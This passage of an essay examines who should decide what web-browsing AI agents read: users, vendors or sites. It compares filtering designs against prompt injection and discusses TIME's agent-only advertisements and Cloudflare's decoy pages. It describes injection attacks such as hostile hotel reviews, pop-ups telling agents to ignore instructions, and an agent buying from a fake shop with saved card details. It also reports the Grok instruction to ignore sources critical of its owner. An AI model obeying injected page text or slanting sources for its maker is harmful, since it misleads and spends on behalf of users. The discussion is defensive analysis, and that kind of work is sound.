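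Nottingham also explains why it helps to have a browser between a person and a service. Someone who installs a service's own program may have to trust it with everything on her computer, whereas a browser gives the service only limited access. He admits that a handful of browsers cannot represent everyone's interests well.

Web standards call a browser a "user agent", a term that Cory Doctorow's blog, Pluralistic, describes as a holdover from a time when technologists were trying to build a digital world that served its users. Robin Berjon bases an argument on the term in *The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents*. A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or trustee, whom the law requires to put a client's interests first. The paper is about browsers, so its argument too has to be extended to cover language models.

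More recently, *The Web is for People* (Appelquist, 2026) applies W3C's ordering directly to AI. Appelquist co-chairs W3C's Advisory Board but was writing in a personal capacity. He argues that AI systems are not people and often serve the commercial aims of large companies, so their needs should always come after those of human users. W3C was still debating the question that spring. According to a report republished by API Evangelist, W3C's Technical Architecture Group discussed in London whether the web's principles should adapt to AI systems or AI systems should adapt to the principles.

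W3C's *User Agents*, published in October 2026, counts generative AI systems as user agents if they summarise websites, help people use them or act on people's behalf. A user agent has duties of protection, honesty and loyalty to its user. Protection includes helping the user avoid deception, which would cover removing the injection from the hotel page. Loyalty means putting the user's interests above everyone else's, including those of the software's maker.

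Honesty bears most directly on filters. Software that transforms content in ways the user cannot readily observe should give her meaningful visibility into its sources, its actions and their results. This requirement is new and does not appear in W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft from two months earlier. It seems to count against Agent Browser Shield's instruction that agents should not report removed content as missing. But the requirement has no formal force, because neither W3C nor its members endorse notes of this kind.

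### Three meanings of "the user's values"

In *It's not just the cats*, Berjon thinks technologists should be more precise about what they mean by "putting users first". He favours the capabilities approach, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they are actually able to do. A filter's maker needs to be even more precise, because "the user's values" could mean what she has told the agent to do now, what she generally prefers, or what she would endorse if she thought it over.

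Suppose the traveller has given the agent only her original request, with its €300 limit. She is a light sleeper, blocks advertisements on her own computer and always declines travel insurance. If she thought about it, she would agree that her dislike of advertising isn't worth €45. She would also want to consider insurance this time, because her mother is ill and she may have to cancel.

| On the page | Following her instructions | Following her settled preferences | Following what she would endorse on reflection |
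|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, €22 | Untick it, because it takes the total over €300 | Untick it and hide the offer | Untick it but leave the offer visible |
| Sponsored listing, €240 | Keep it, because it fits the budget | Remove it | Keep it, marked as an advertisement |
| Complaint about building work | No guidance, because she did not mention noise | Keep it | Keep it |

All three filters would remove the injection, but they would treat the sponsored listing and the insurance offer differently. A vendor who promises to follow the user's values therefore has not said what the filter will do with either one.

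Pattison and colleagues use more than one of these meanings. Their case against blocking depends on what the user has authorised, which is closest to her instructions. But when they explain why agents would be good for people, they hope for an interface built around users' "reflectively endorsed goals". A traveller can authorise an agent to book a room without telling it anything about those goals.

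Her instructions are the easiest of the three standards to check, but they don't cover most of what is on the page. An agent can learn her settled preferences from her past choices, but it has to keep a record of her habits, and those habits may not suit this trip. What she would endorse on reflection is the most attractive standard and the hardest to observe. A vendor who claimed to know it could defend almost any edit, including one she had refused, and would again be overriding her for her own good.

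A sensible compromise is to obey her instructions and use her settled preferences where she has given none. If the agent guessed that she would endorse something else on reflection, it would ask her rather than overrule her. The agent would mention the €240 room and let her decide.

W3C warns designers that people often lack the information to answer confirmation requests well, and that frequent requests lead to fatigue and automatic answers. It advises asking only in exceptional cases. An agent should probably ask the user about a cheaper room or early-morning drilling, but not about a cookie banner.

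### What people want from agents

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. Each participant judged nine everyday tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. They wanted the most automation in travel, averaging 2.40 on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), but only 21.1% of answers about travel favoured handing over the entire task. Across all areas, participants trusted an AI agent less (3.02 out of 5) than a human worker (3.41) or a person and an AI working together (3.43).

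Participants who wanted any automation also described how the AI should do the task. In about two thirds of their answers they asked for help or suggestions, and in almost half they asked the AI to do the work itself, with a quarter asking for both. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Participants explicitly demanded to review or decide in 8.8% of answers, and asked for sources, reasons or proof in 3.3%. These figures probably understate the demand for control, since people often don't mention conditions they take for granted.

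The participants had all used AI before, and 61.9% felt positive about it, so Americans in general may be less willing to delegate. Wheeler and colleagues also cite a 2025 Pew survey in which most American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

This evidence fits the view that users should keep the final say while an agent does most of the work. It is less informative about filters, because the survey covered what agents should do, not what they should be allowed to read. A traveller could insist on approving every booking and still not know that a filter had hidden a cheaper room from her agent. She can approve or reject only the options she hears about, so she also needs some control over what the filter removes.

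### Who chooses the defaults

Few travellers will write a rule about pre-ticked boxes. Kapoor and colleagues assume that few will build their own agents either, and they look to small companies to build agents for them. Someone else will therefore choose most of the settings. A critic can say that "the user's values" will in practice be the vendor's guess about those values, or the vendor's own values presented as the user's.

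Defenders can reply that a default may serve someone who did not choose it. A client doesn't write her lawyer's professional rules, but the lawyer still works for her. W3C similarly holds that preinstalled software must be loyal to the user, even if she accepted it passively and regardless of who pays for it. On this view, the test of a default is whether the user's interests guided the choice.

A test like this needs a way to catch vendors who fail it. Whitt's *Rise of the Knowmebots* (2025) quotes security expert Bruce Schneier, who asks whether a chatbot chose a hotel because it was best for the customer or because the hotel paid a kickback. Whitt wants personal agents to work under duties of care and loyalty because he thinks they may otherwise become "double agents". In *Designing Loyalty* (2026), Genasci Smith, Wu and King make a similar proposal for the companies that develop and deploy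 agents. According to Forkast, they think disclosure is not enough because users often cannot see the conflicts of interest. Forkast also describes a draft bill, released by Senator Mark Warner in June 2026, that would impose on agents fiduciary-style duties that users could not waive.

An earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries never took hold in law. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks thinks it failed because platforms lack what fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, real delegation by the user, and vulnerability that comes from trust. A booking agent seems to meet all three requirements, since the traveller gives it one job, hands over the decision, and relies on a report she can't easily check.

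Cheong, Hua and colleagues are more doubtful in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, because a provider's policies and instructions that the user never sees also shape what an agent does. Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably loyal, and that a company that serves users at first may later stop doing so. They call for openly available models and easy switching between providers, but switching would help only if another provider offered better filters.

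Even a perfectly loyal vendor can guess wrong, because a single default has to serve travellers with different needs. Nottingham admits that IETF engineers have no special insight into what is good for end users, and he tells them to consult the people affected. A vendor can do this more easily than a standards body, because its agent can ask each user. On this view, the best default probably removes only what hardly anyone would want, such as injections, and leaves the rest until the user expresses a preference.

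### Filters that confirm prejudices

A user may also want a filter that leaves her worse informed. She might ask for one that hides reviews by guests with foreign names, or every news article that criticises her party. Such a filter would follow her instructions and probably match her settled preferences too.

Defenders can answer that adults are free to choose what they read. Someone who buys only one newspaper has made a similar choice, and nobody thinks the newsagent should give her a second one. Pattison and colleagues accept that agents that select news carry particular risks. But they argue that platforms already steer people's attention in ways that serve the platforms, so the alternative is not a neutral view of the web.

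A newspaper reader at least knows that other papers exist, but someone who gave her agent a filtering rule a year ago may have forgotten it and may assume the agent's summary is complete. W3C's duty of honesty partly addresses this, because the agent could tell her that it had left out some articles under a rule she made.

A user might reject some of these filters on reflection. Many people who ask for agreeable news would not want to be wrong about whether their party is losing. But a committed bigot might still endorse her filter after long thought, and her own values then give no reason to refuse her.

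Any further limit has to come from the interests of other people, and work in this tradition gives them some weight. Nottingham's definition of end users includes people whom a system affects even though they don't use it, such as someone in a photograph, and he wants engineers to minimise harm when users' needs conflict. Pattison and colleagues would let platforms prevent an agent from doing anything that would be unlawful for its user. Neither limit clearly protects the guests whose reviews the traveller hides, although they lose a reader. That seems acceptable when one traveller does it, however ugly her reasons, because she was never obliged to read the reviews. A vendor that gave the same filter to millions of people by default could not use this defence, because those people would not have chosen the filter.

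### When an employer is the principal

Suppose the trip is for work. The traveller's company supplies the agent, pays for the room and allows only hotels on an approved list. The company has authorised the purchase, but she will be sleeping there, so it is unclear which of them the filter should serve.

This problem arose with browsers long before AI agents. *The Browser Is The User's Agent. But Who Is The User?*, an essay by someone who spent 15 years in the mobile phone industry, describes how the Windows Phone 7 browser blocked people from downloading unprotected MP3 files. The people holding the phones were nominally the browser's users, but it enforced a restriction against them.

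An agent can refuse to book a hotel above the company's price limit without being disloyal to its user, because the company is paying. A strict reading of Nottingham and W3C would imply otherwise, since Nottingham lists employers separately from end users and W3C puts the user's interests above those of any other party.

W3C's discussion of commitments suggests a better answer. A user may accept a restriction in return for a service, and her software can then enforce that restriction without being disloyal. The restriction must apply only to that service and not affect her other data and choices, and she must be free to leave. An employee who books through her company's agent accepts the company's budget and list in much the same way, though she may find it harder to leave her employer's system than a website.

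This entitles the company to narrow her options, but not to mislead her about the ones that remain. If its filter hides the complaint about building work so that she won't ask for a more expensive hotel, the company is using her agent against her. She might still have to stay there, but if she knew about the building work, she could ask for a room at the back.

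## The case for protective filtering by the vendor

A traveller can tell her agent to hide advertisements, but she can't write a rule against an attack she has never heard of. The agent's vendor is better placed to stop such attacks because it can watch for them across all its customers and pay people to study them. Defenders of protective filtering therefore think the vendor should remove dangerous content by default. Their case comes mostly from computer security and starts with the limitations of language models.

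### Why a model cannot guard itself

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to send commands and data separately, so that the database treats whatever a visitor types as data. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from everything it has received. Developers can make attacks less likely to work by training models to give priority to their instructions or by putting tags around untrusted text. David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever stop these attacks completely, and Iqbal quotes OpenAI to the same effect.

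This matters more because agents can act as well as talk. For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with AI agents early that year. In all seven, the agent saw pages as the user would, personalised to her account, and in four it could also type into them. Anyone who misleads such an agent can do some of what its user can do. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, it entered the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking anyone.

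If an attacker can persuade a model that holds the user's authority, relying on the model to police itself leaves the decision to the component under attack. Iqbal concludes that oversight must happen outside the model, "in code that page content cannot persuade".

That conclusion supports some outside protection, but not necessarily protection that hides anything from the agent. David C would rather limit what an agent can do than rely on keeping malicious text away from it. He repeats a rule from other security researchers that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that has read a stranger's hotel review could then do only what the traveller would let the stranger do, so it could not pay with her card.

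The rule also supports one of the better arguments for filtering. If an agent loses the power to pay when it reads strangers' words, an agent that never reads them can keep that power. The traveller gives up the reviews, and in return the agent can finish the booking by itself.

Iqbal's own system, INTACT, avoids that trade-off. It leaves the page's content in place but shows the model one element at a time, so the text of a review cannot affect what the agent does with the payment button. It also asks the user before acting on anything a third party put there. Iqbal planted attacks in 1,091 real pages and told the model to obey them. An ordinary agent followed 73.1% of them. With INTACT, 12.8% led to a request for the user's approval, and none went further. But a model that sees one element at a time cannot compare two prices, which is a large part of booking a hotel. A filter lets the agent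 read whatever remains of the page as a whole. INTACT also took an average of 83 seconds to plan a task, instead of 2.5, though Iqbal expects that running steps in parallel would recover much of that time.

### How Prismata decides what to remove

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a filter built on the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. The filter sorts a page's content by who wrote it: the site's developers, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, or outsiders such as advertisers. A policy model chooses which sources the task needs. It receives only the user's request, so no text on the page can influence it. Ordinary code removes the other sources before the agent reads the page. If the task needs strangers' content, the agent can read it but not click on it.

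Sorting the content is harder because it requires examining the page. Prismata uses language models for this too, but restricts each one's input. Web pages consist of boxes inside boxes, and a labelling model works inwards from the outermost box. At each step, it receives only the current box and the ones around it. If a box has a heading such as "Reviews", everything inside it counts as users' content, without any model having to read the reviews. An inner box can never receive more trust than the box that contains it. Villa and Tan took this idea from Kenneth Biba's 1977 model of computer security, in which less trusted information may not affect more trusted information.

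A further check covers every button, link and field. A model takes the user's task, the element and the boxes around it, and judges whether the task calls for using the element. The element then gets the stricter of the two permissions. To gain control of a button, an attacker would need to place text in one of the boxes around it, with no heading or similar clue before the text to show that it is untrusted. Villa and Tan used language models to find untrusted content in 5,664 stored pages and looked for such openings. Of 90,408 pieces, 1,086 enclosed something an agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those lacked a clue. All but 15 of the 94 were ordinary links, which should not be able to change anything on a well-built site.

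Prismata was tested in WebArena, a set of working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from March 2026. The test used three kinds of pop-up to distract the agent. One offered a shortcut, one said the task was already complete, and one ordered the agent to ignore its instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the pop-up.

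| | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

Attackers who adapted their pop-ups also failed every time, on a smaller set of 20 tasks. The loss of 3.3 percentage points when nobody is attacking amounts to about one success in nine, because this agent completed fewer than a third of its tasks to begin with. Pop-ups are also a favourable test for a filter, since hardly any task needs them. The results are weaker evidence about an injection inside a review that the user has asked the agent to read. Prismata would leave that review visible and rely on limiting what the agent can click.

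Iqbal objects that Prismata's labels still depend on a language model's judgement, and that whatever the labels miss reaches an agent that reads the whole page. The labels can also be too strict. On 20 pages that an expert labelled by hand, one of the labelling models removed or blocked about a sixth of what the expert would have kept.

On the hotel page, what gets filtered would depend largely on how the traveller worded her request. If she asked only for two nights in Lisbon under €300, the policy model might class other guests' opinions as unnecessary, and the complaint about building work would be removed along with the injection. If she asked for somewhere quiet, the reviews would probably stay. The agent would see the insurance because it is the site's own content. But if the check on buttons classed insurance as irrelevant to the task, the agent might be able to read the ticked box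 but not untick it.

### Google's safeguards in Chrome

Google applies some of the same ideas in Chrome, whose agent can browse and fill in forms for the user. Parker describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the agent proposes and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but none of the page's unfiltered text. If the injected review led the agent to propose typing a card number into another website, the critic could veto the action without having read the review. Chrome also asks for the user's approval before the agent signs in with a saved password or visits a banking site, and tries to ask before the agent buys anything.

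It is harder to establish what Chrome hides. Parker's design hides embedded frames unrelated to the task, but he acknowledged that the first version tracked only sites where the agent could both read and act, with no separate list of read-only sites. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome a month or two later, its agent read frames from other sites. This does not show that Google's description was wrong, because they had mostly asked the agent to summarise a page or answer questions about it, and a frame might count as relevant to such a request.

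Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, gives Google's account as of August. It still includes the critic, the approvals and a log of the agent's steps. Berschadski says that Chrome limits the agent to sites relevant to its task, but he doesn't mention hidden frames, so it is unclear whether the agent now reads pages with or without their advertisements. Meanwhile, Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, reports that Google has opened the feature to paying subscribers in India.

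### Acting without asking

The moral case for letting the vendor decide begins with its knowledge of attacks. Google runs automated systems that build malicious test sites to try out new attacks on its agent, and it can quickly send a fix to every copy of Chrome. A traveller can do neither, and much of the hostile text is in parts of the page that she would never see. Warnings don't fully make up for this, because people often fail to notice security warnings or act on them, according to research cited by Roesner and Kohlbrenner.

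The safety of other people is a stronger reason for filtering. A traveller might be willing to risk her own card, but a hijacked agent acts in her name. Villa and Tan point out that attackers can use a site's ordinary features, such as direct messages and reviews. A hijacked agent might write to her friends, or post the same injection where other people's agents will read it. On a work account, it could leak her colleagues' files. She can't accept those risks for them. In this respect a filter against injections is like a car's brakes, which the law requires partly because other people use the road. This argument would even justify a vendor in stopping users from switching the filter off, which the argument from the user's own values would not justify.

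Defenders add that the vendor can't sensibly ask the user first. As Iqbal puts it, asking about every step would defeat the purpose of an agent. But Iqbal's own results suggest that a vendor can ask more often than this argument implies. INTACT planned 1,091 ordinary tasks, and only 112 involved acting on a third party's content, so asking only in those cases would not have interrupted the user in the other 979. In about half of the 112, the agent was just answering a cookie notice or similar dialog.

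So a vendor can reasonably ask for the user's approval before an agent takes a rare, risky action. Asking the traveller whether her agent should read a suspicious review is less practical, because she would have to read the review herself to decide, and she is using an agent so that she doesn't have to.

### What people agree to when they accept a spam filter

Villa and Tan compare Prismata to spam filters, which are worth having even though they make mistakes. The comparison also suggests a moral defence, since email providers have removed spam for decades without asking about each message, and few customers mind. Hardly anyone knows the filtering rules, and a provider that published them in detail would help spammers.

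Most people never explicitly agreed to spam filtering, since the filter came with the account. Philosophers distinguish two weaker kinds of consent. Someone gives tacit consent by continuing to use a service when she knows what it does. Hypothetical consent is what she would agree to if asked. Hypothetical consent is weak support by itself, because a vendor could claim it for almost any edit. It is more convincing for spam because nearly everyone would agree to the filter, most people know it exists, and they can usually open the spam folder to look for a missing message.

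People accept spam filtering for one purpose, to keep junk out of the inbox. They have no view on most individual deletions, so their consent covers only filtering that serves that purpose. A provider that sent a competitor's newsletters to the spam folder would exceed that consent, even if it used the same software.

Filters for agents can't yet rely on this kind of consent as much, because fewer people know about them and users have no equivalent of the spam folder. Prismata removes content from the agent's observation, and Villa and Tan don't describe any way for the user to see it afterwards. Chrome's log lists what the agent did, but Google does not say that it also lists what Chrome withheld. A vendor could fix this fairly easily by saving the removed text where the user can open it and the agent can't.

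### Four purposes of vendor editing

The security argument justifies editing an agent's input to block attacks, and a vendor can recognise many attacks without judging which hotel a user should book. But vendors also edit input to make agents more accurate, reduce computing costs and serve their own interests, and the security argument does not automatically justify those edits.

Editing for accuracy means removing content that might lead the agent to a worse answer, such as an outdated price or a review that looks fake. The vendor then has to judge what is true or relevant, and its knowledge of attacks doesn't help much. Villa and Tan don't propose this kind of editing. They consider fake reviews that promote one product over another a problem for the site's moderators and the agent's own reasoning, and Prismata doesn't try to catch them. Dark patterns are a borderline case, because the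 argument for removing them depends partly on how easily they sway agents.

*SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the software around an agent routinely selects what the model sees to stay within strict token limits. Saving money this way is fine, and users may benefit from a cheaper agent, but the vendor should tell them what they are getting. A surveyor may likewise offer a cheap inspection that leaves out the roof, provided the customer knows. A vendor whose "safety" filter mainly shortens pages deserves some suspicion, because protection can cost more. In a 20-task comparison, Prismata raised the bill for running the models from $1.11 to $1.62 because its checks require extra calls.

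The vendor's own interest is the hardest purpose to detect, because one edit can serve all four and nobody outside the company can tell which of them counted. If a vendor masks the twelve hotel reviews, it removes the injection along with opinions it may consider unreliable, and the page costs less to process. If the vendor earns a commission from this hotel, it has also hidden a complaint that might have lost it a sale.

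Outsiders can at least ask whether a narrower edit would have protected the traveller equally well. Pattison and colleagues apply a similar test to platforms that block agents, and it seems just as suitable for vendors. A vendor that can reliably find the twelfth review needs some other reason to mask the first eleven. Often, though, the vendor can't be sure of finding it. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways. A vendor that masks every review may therefore be acting in good faith.

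*SafeHarness* describes a narrower edit. It removes invisible characters and HTML comments, searches for phrases common in attacks, and passes suspicious passages to a second model, which must keep the facts and drop the commands. If one guest had written both the injection and the complaint about building work, the complaint could survive. But the second model has to read the attack and might follow its commands. Lin and colleagues combined this filter with checks on the agent's actions and reduced successful attacks by about 42% on average, but many still worked.

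### The Grok instruction

An edit can favour a vendor's owner. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its instructions included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports xAI's own explanation, given by Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's founders. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone, believing it would help. He also said that the company removed it once users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. According to the technology site eWeek, Babuschkin said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and that the colleagues who reviewed the code missed the change. The Decoder (2025) quotes him as saying that the line was "obviously not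 in line with our values".

This was an instruction, although VentureBeat called it a filter. It told the model to disregard the sources, which a filter would have removed before they reached the model. A model may fail to follow such an instruction, and VentureBeat describes a user who got Grok to attack both men anyway.

The case still matters for filters, because a vendor could pursue the same aim with a filter as with a line like this one. The employee may have thought the line would improve accuracy, if he or she believed that the accusations were unfair. But it selected sources by whom they criticised, regardless of whether the accusations were true. One of the two people it shielded owned xAI, so whatever the employee intended, the line served the company's interests at the expense of people who wanted an answer.

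Users could catch the instruction to ignore certain articles because xAI lets anyone read Grok's instructions, and Babuschkin offered this as evidence that the system was working. If a programmer had instead written code to drop the same articles from the search results, users could not have found the change by reading the instructions. Filters therefore need more outside checking than instructions do.

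### Limits on the vendor's power

Defenders of filtering can answer that the Grok case is a reason to limit the vendor's power rather than abolish it. The vendor can be allowed to remove attacks but not criticism. Airport security staff, similarly, may take a passenger's knife but not her newspaper, and few people would let knives through for fear that staff might take newspapers too.

Defenders of vendor filtering can also point out that some designs make a limit on filtering easier to keep. Prismata's policy model never sees the page, so it can't single out a source for its comments about Musk or anyone else. It has to keep all of a hotel's guest reviews or drop them all, so a vendor that wanted to hide one bad review would have to hide the good ones too, and users might notice. This is an advantage over a filter that judges each passage by its content. The protection is incomplete because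 the vendor writes the policy model's instructions and could tell it that hotel bookings never require reviews.

Critics may reply that almost anything can count as a threat if the vendor defines the word. A vendor could call a rival's offer a distraction, and distraction a security risk. The best response is probably to give vendors a different degree of freedom for each purpose. They would be allowed to remove attacks without asking, and where other people are at risk, they would not have to let users turn this off. They could edit for accuracy by default, as long as users can see this and stop it. They could also cut text to save money if they say so, but they could not remove anything to benefit themselves.

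On the hotel page, this would allow the vendor to delete the injection and, unless the traveller objects, the countdown. The sponsored listing is less straightforward because anyone with a budget can use advertising space to put words in front of an agent, and Google prioritises attacks through advertisements in its testing. A vendor might therefore hide the €240 room for reasons unrelated to the room. But the vendor could show the listing only to the traveller, since text that could hijack the agent can't hijack her.

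## The case for the site's control over what agents see

A filter changes a page that neither the traveller nor the vendor made, whichever of them writes the rules. The hotel site's operator wrote the booking page, pays for the servers that deliver it and earns money from the sponsored listing. Defenders of the site's control think this gives the operator a say in how agents read the page. Some also think the operator should be allowed to show agents a different page from the one people see.

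### What a site can fairly claim

When an agent tells the traveller what a hotel offers, she will probably take the report as the hotel's own account. If a filter has changed "No, I'd rather pay full price" to "No thanks", the hotel will seem more polite than it is. If a filter drops the line saying the rate is non-refundable, she may blame the hotel for hiding it. The site can therefore fairly object to being misquoted, just as a novelist can object to a publisher who sells an abridgement as the full text. But a novelist can't object to a reader who skips the battle scenes, because authors don't usually decide how much of their work anyone reads.

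Serving pages also costs money. Retail Insight Network reports that Amazon, in a lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, complained of significant costs from tracking and blocking an unwanted shopping agent. Some of that expense came from Amazon's own decision to keep the agent out, but agents also use servers that someone else pays for. This is a reason to let a site limit how many pages agents request, or charge for them. It is a weak reason to let the site control what happens to a page afterwards, since hiding an advertisement on the traveller's computer puts no extra load on the hotel's server.

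The claim about advertising is harder to dismiss. Many pages are free because advertisers expect visitors to see their ads, and an agent with an ad filter uses the information without giving the site anything in return. One user doing this makes little difference, but a vendor that strips ads for millions of users could make the page unprofitable to publish, and then those users would lose it too. The usual reply is that visitors never promised to look at ads, just as television viewers never promised to sit through commercials. That answers the charge of breaking a promise, but not the worry about who will pay for the page. A site could address that worry by charging agents or refusing those that hide ads, without controlling what agents see.

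A site may also want to write differently for different audiences. Hotels have long given travel agencies a rate sheet and guests a brochure, and the two aren't expected to match. A site that writes a plain-text page for agents, or product listings that machines can act on more easily, is helping its readers. The agents' version can leave out photographs, but all versions should agree on anything that matters to the person relying on them, such as whether a hotel room has a sea view.

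### TIME's edition for machines

TIME, the American magazine, has gone further than most publishers in treating AI agents as a separate audience. In June 2026 it began converting its web pages into Markdown for AI systems with Mobian, an advertising technology company, and by July it was selling advertisements in the Markdown versions. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* gives the companies' account. The first buyers were Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute, a professional body. Each advertisement consists of questions and answers about the advertiser, under a label with the advertiser's name and a notice that the content is sponsored. TIME sells one per page, at a premium price it won't disclose.

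Mark Howard, TIME's chief operating officer, told Digiday that TIME's site now gets more traffic from bots than from people on most days. Jonah Goodhart, who runs Mobian, thinks agents may be a more important audience than humans. He said an advertiser who influences a person has influenced only that person, but one who influences ChatGPT is "influencing potentially all of ChatGPT".

The companies did not explain how TIME delivers these pages, so Kin Lane, who writes the API Evangelist blog, tried to find out. Every browser and crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) sends a short text to identify itself. In *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) describes requesting the same addresses under several different names.

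| Name given to TIME's server | What came back |
|---|---|
| Chrome | The ordinary web page |
| Crawlers and agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity | Markdown, with an advertisement on about a quarter of the pages |
| Search crawlers of Google and Bing, and Google's AI training crawler | The ordinary web page |
| Crawlers of Meta and Common Crawl, which archives the web | A refusal |

The second group includes agents that fetch a page when a user asks about it, so the advertisements can reach someone who has just told her assistant to read an article. Any advertisement came before the article and made up 41% to 70% of the document. Its questions were ones people might ask a chatbot, such as "What online banks have no ATM fees?", and each answer named the advertiser first.

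*TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In* (Schmalbach, 2026) describes a second test with similar results. Schmalbach fetched a health article that took 303,235 bytes as a web page and 13,409 as Markdown. That article carried no advertisement, but the Markdown version of TIME's list of the best inventions of 2025 contained one for Ally, a bank that the version for people did not mention. According to MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier*, the technology site The Register repeated the test and got the same results.

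Schmalbach also reported that TIME was blocking two of OpenAI's crawlers, one that collects training data and one that fetches pages for people using ChatGPT. The apparent block was probably an artefact of the testing tool. Lane at first got the same refusals using curl, a common command-line program, but when he sent the same crawler names from a Python script, he received the Markdown pages and the advertisements. He suspects that TIME's delivery network examines how a program sets up its encrypted connection, and refuses requests that carry the name of OpenAI's crawler but connect the way curl does. Both men were impersonating crawlers, so neither directly observed what the real ones receive.

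Lane found another mismatch, independent of the tool, between TIME's terms and its server's behavior. TIME publishes a file stating that four AI companies, including OpenAI and Perplexity, may use its content and that all others may not. Anthropic is not among the four, but TIME's server sent Markdown and advertisements to every Anthropic crawler that Lane imitated. A site that wants agents to respect its terms should at least apply them on its own server.

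### Cloaking with a label on it

Lane calls TIME's arrangement textbook cloaking, which search engines have long penalised. Search engines rank a page by its text, and a searcher who clicks on a result and finds something else has wasted her time. Lane presumes TIME is careful to show Google the ordinary page to avoid such a penalty. Rob Derow of Boston Consulting Group told Digiday that AI companies might also treat these advertisements as cloaking and penalise the publishers.

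Converting the article to Markdown and leaving out the pictures does readers no harm, but adding material that only the machine receives is a problem. Suppose someone asks her assistant which bank to use, and the answer draws on Ally's claims and cites TIME. If she opens the page to check, she will not find those claims. She may reasonably conclude that the assistant made them up, when an advertiser supplied them.

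TIME can reply that two people often see different advertisements on the same page, and that it labels the ones it shows to agents although no rule requires it. Lane credits TIME for the labelling. But a person who sees a personalised advertisement can tell that somebody is trying to sell her something. TIME's label goes to the agent, while the person the advertiser hopes to influence sees only the agent's answer. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum view manipulation as hidden influence, and the label discloses the influence to the agent but not to the user.

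The label may not reach the agent either. Systems that search many documents often split them into pieces and retrieve only the pieces that match a question. Lane points out that a piece from the middle of a long advertisement would contain the bank's claims and carry TIME's authority, but not include the label from the top. Digiday adds that it is unclear whether language models treat advertisements differently from articles.

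The label looks even weaker given how Mobian measures success. The company asks AI search engines the advertisement's questions and tracks how visible the brand is in the answers and how favourable and accurate they are. Ally would presumably prefer an answer that simply recommended it to one that began "according to a paid advertisement". The companies may be sincere about disclosure, but they have little commercial reason to make the label hard to lose.

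Two easy changes would make the disclosure reply much more convincing. TIME could repeat the label beside every question and answer, so that any excerpt would include it. It could also link to the machine version from the ordinary page, so that a reader who wondered why her assistant recommended a particular bank could check that version.

A hotel could copy TIME by adding to the agent's version of its page a sponsored answer to "Which hotel in central Lisbon is quietest?" This would be less bad than deleting the guest's complaint about building work, because the agent could still weigh the complaint against the advertisement. But if the agent relied on the advertisement, the traveller would struggle to find out why it had chosen a room above a building site.

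### Decoy pages for unwelcome crawlers

Sites that want to keep machines away from their content can publish a file asking crawlers not to collect it, but some crawlers ignore the file. In March 2025 Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, a service that site owners can switch on against these crawlers. When Cloudflare's network suspects one, it adds links that people cannot see, leading to pages that an AI model wrote in advance. Those pages link to more of the same, and the crawler spends time and computing power on them. A visitor that follows several of the links in a row is almost certainly a bot, because hardly any person would do so. Blocking the crawler would be simpler, but it would alert the operator, who could disguise the crawler and try again.

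To avoid spreading misinformation, Cloudflare filled the decoy pages with real scientific facts unrelated to the site. The pages are still deceptive, because true sentences can create a false impression and the pages work only if the crawler mistakes them for something the site wanted to publish. Someone who leaves her lights on a timer while she is away hopes that burglars will think she is at home. Most people see nothing wrong with this because the burglars plan to rob her, not because the lights are real.

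The same seems true of the decoys. If they are justified, it is because the crawler disregarded a clear refusal and milder measures tend to fail. The accuracy of the text matters for a different reason. It protects people who have done nothing wrong, such as someone who may later ask a question of a model that learned from those pages and could be harmed by an answer based on invented chemistry.

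Even for bystanders, though, accuracy is only a partial safeguard, because readers assume that what a hotel publishes relates to the hotel. For example, an accurate page about the life cycle of the bedbug on a hotel's site could give an agent a poor impression of the rooms.

The justification also depends on identifying the visitor correctly. A booking agent, unlike a crawler that collects training data, has a person waiting for its answer. If the network mistook the traveller's agent for a scraper, she would pay for it to read about biology, and it might report that the hotel had no rooms. A site that doesn't want such agents can block them openly. When Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September 2026, it showed users a pop-up about an unauthorised agent breaking its terms (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). However annoying that was, Muse's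 users knew it had been blocked and could shop elsewhere or do it themselves.

### Axel Springer and the ad blocker

A site may also object to what happens to a page after it reaches the user. The German publisher Axel Springer has spent years fighting Adblock Plus, a browser extension from Eyeo. Springer first tried to have it banned under competition law. As heise online's *Copyright* recounts, that attempt finally failed in 2018, and Springer's lawyers turned to copyright.

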